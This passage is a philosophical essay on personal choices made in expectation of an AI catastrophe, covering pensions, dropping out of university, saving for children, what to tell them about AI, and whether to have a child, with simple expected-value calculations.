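A single person who spends her pension on travel and regrets it at 70 has been unlucky or foolish, but she may have wronged nobody. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that if a man's extravagance leaves him unable to support his family or pay his debts, others can rightly condemn or even punish him for failing his family and creditors, but not for the extravagance itself.

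Suppose a husband expects catastrophe by 2035 and wants to stop paying into his pension. His wife gave up her career to raise their children, so she will depend on that pension too. Stopping would give them a little more money to enjoy if he is right, but if he is wrong, she will be poor at 70 because of a forecast she never believed. He therefore needs her agreement before he stops. He could instead cut his own spending and use that money as he likes.

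The public's claim is weaker. Suppose a woman spends everything, lives to 85 and draws £8,000 a year in means-tested benefits for twenty years. Taxpayers will have paid £160,000, and some of them went without holidays to save. But societies provide such benefits partly for people who plan badly, and it would be harsh to treat every bad plan as cheating. Her conduct looks worse if she counted on the benefits from the start. She could avoid this complaint by first saving enough to stay off benefits and spending only the rest. None of this applies to people too poor to save.

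### Leaving university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left in 2024. She told Forbes she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate", according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Adam Kaufman left physics and computer science at Harvard to work on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI at Redwood Research, according to the blog post *No Fate But What We Make*.

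Blair's fear is not in itself a strong reason to leave, since studying can be worthwhile even for a student who never graduates. Whether she should leave depends on what she would do instead. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, and she was still posting AI safety newsletters in April 2026. On a normal four-year schedule she would have graduated in 2027. So far she has given up a degree she might well have lived to receive, but has gained about two years' experience in the field she wanted to join.

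Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, told Forbes that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at university is a year lost from a short career. He expected AI to automate the whole economy in perhaps five or six years. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called AGI within five years extremely unlikely.

A student who is unsure which of them is right can work out what each choice would be worth. Suppose she has two years left, that a degree would make each later year of work 30% more valuable, and that her career will end either in 6 years or in 40, with even odds. Counting in years of work without a degree,

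leaving: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 40 = 23

finishing: 0.5 × 1.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.3 × 38 = 27.3.

She should finish her degree. Leaving is better only if the chance of the short career is above 92%, because she loses little by finishing if AI arrives early, and the degree helps her for decades if it doesn't. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe can reasonably value early years more. If the short and long careers are equally likely, she should leave if a year's work in the short one is worth more than about twelve times as much as a year's work in the long one. That might be true of unusually useful safety research, but it is hard to believe of most first jobs.

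The decision depends largely on whether she can come back. A student who takes an agreed leave of absence may be able to return to the same course. One who withdraws may have to apply again, and either student could lose a scholarship or a visa. She should get the terms in writing before she goes. If she stays, she can still leave next year, although the job may have gone to someone else by then.

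People's wishes also change while they are away. Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University in 2022 to work at the Center for AI Safety, and by 2023 he had told Marketplace that he didn't think he would return. He may simply have found work he preferred. But a student who tells her parents that she is leaving for only a year should recognise that she might never return, especially if they have been paying the fees.

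### What parents owe the children they have

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they weren't saving for their children, then 8 and 6, to go to university. Sharon said she had had many arguments about it, and that the family was taking an extra, very expensive holiday instead.

The holiday was for the children too, and university may be pointless by the time they are 18. But children can't save for themselves, and they will bear most of the loss if the forecast is wrong. A parent who saves £2,000 a year for ten years at a 5% return will have about £25,000. In an ordinary account, that money could pay for a degree, a year without work or whatever training people need in 2035. Doubting that universities will last is a good reason to avoid a savings plan that penalises other uses, but not a reason to save nothing. The children will need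 money if they are alive and machines don't provide for them, so parents should plan for that future even if they think it unlikely.

Schooling is harder to replace. A girl who stops learning mathematics at 9 because her parents expect machines to do it can't easily make up the lost years at 16. If they keep her in school and the transition comes, she will have lost only some time to dull lessons. She also gets friends and independence from school, whatever happens to the job market. Parents can still change the emphasis, for instance by letting her keep up the cello instead of giving her extra coaching for a profession they expect to disappear.

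Parents also have to decide what to tell their children about AI. A doctoral student can compare her supervisor's opinion with other forecasts, but an eight-year-old will usually believe what her father tells her about the end of the world. If she asks whether robots will kill everyone, he can truthfully say that some people worry about it, that others disagree, and that many adults are working to keep people safe. He shouldn't promise her that nothing bad can happen. A 16-year-old choosing his school subjects needs a fuller answer, with probabilities, because the choice is partly his and he will live with it longer than his parents will.

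### Whether to have a child

Krueger has chosen not to have children, and his fear of AI has influenced how he arranged his life. Someone may make the same choice because they couldn't bear to watch a child face a danger they couldn't prevent, or because they want the time for their work. Either reason is good enough, since nobody has a duty to have a child. It is harder to say whether having one would be wrong.

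The argument that it would be wrong to have a child starts from a couple who know that any child they conceive will die of an inherited disease at ten, after a healthy childhood. Many people think such a couple should not conceive, especially if they could use a donor to have a different child who would live longer. A couple who expect an AI catastrophe in ten years seem to be in the same position.

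One difference is that no donor can help them. Every child born in 2027 will face the same danger, so they must choose between a child whose life may be short and no child. Another is that they don't know that catastrophe will come. If there is an even chance of it after ten years, and the child would otherwise live to 80, she can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 45 years.

For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. Few people conclude that nearly all our ancestors wronged their children by having them, though those ancestors had far less control over whether they conceived than people do today.

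The argument also depends on the claim that ten good years are worse for a child than never existing, which is hard to accept. Ten years of games, stories and friends are good for the person who has them, even though dying at ten would be a terrible loss. Some philosophers reply that no amount of happiness can justify creating someone who will suffer, because nobody would have missed the happiness if she had never existed. But every child will suffer something and eventually die, so anyone who accepts this reply should oppose having children at all, with or without AI.

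The risk that a child will be miserable is a better reason to hesitate over having her than the risk that she will die young. AI might leave people alive in servitude, or leave a child poor for eighty years in a world where nobody needs her work. It would be wrong for a couple to have a child if they thought her life was likely to be so bad that she would wish she had never been born. Ordinary poverty is rarely that bad, and nobody has good evidence about how likely anything much worse is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% is guessing, and has to decide how much weight to give that guess against the decades of happiness the child would probably have.

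One reason people give for not having children in a warming world is that each extra person adds to the emissions that harm everyone else. This reason has no close parallel for AI, because a baby born in 2027 will not bring the transition any nearer. The nearest equivalent is that her parents might have spent the time on AI safety, but if people may keep any time for themselves, raising a child must be among the most justified uses of it.

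The other reason is that the child will have to live in a hotter and more dangerous world. This is closer to the worry about mass job loss than to the worry about extinction. In both cases the child would probably live a full life, but a harder one, and her parents' money and citizenship would affect how hard. Savings and relatives who would help can reduce these risks considerably, so a couple with neither has more reason to wait. But many people have given their children good lives in poor and dangerous places.

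Waiting to see how AI develops is much riskier for some people who want children than for others. A woman of 28 who waits five years will probably still be able to have a child, but a woman of 38 who does the same may not. Even the younger woman may learn little by waiting, since forecasters may disagree as much when she is 33 as they do now. If the older woman wants a child and expects that the child's life would be worth living, she has no strong moral reason to wait for forecasters to agree.
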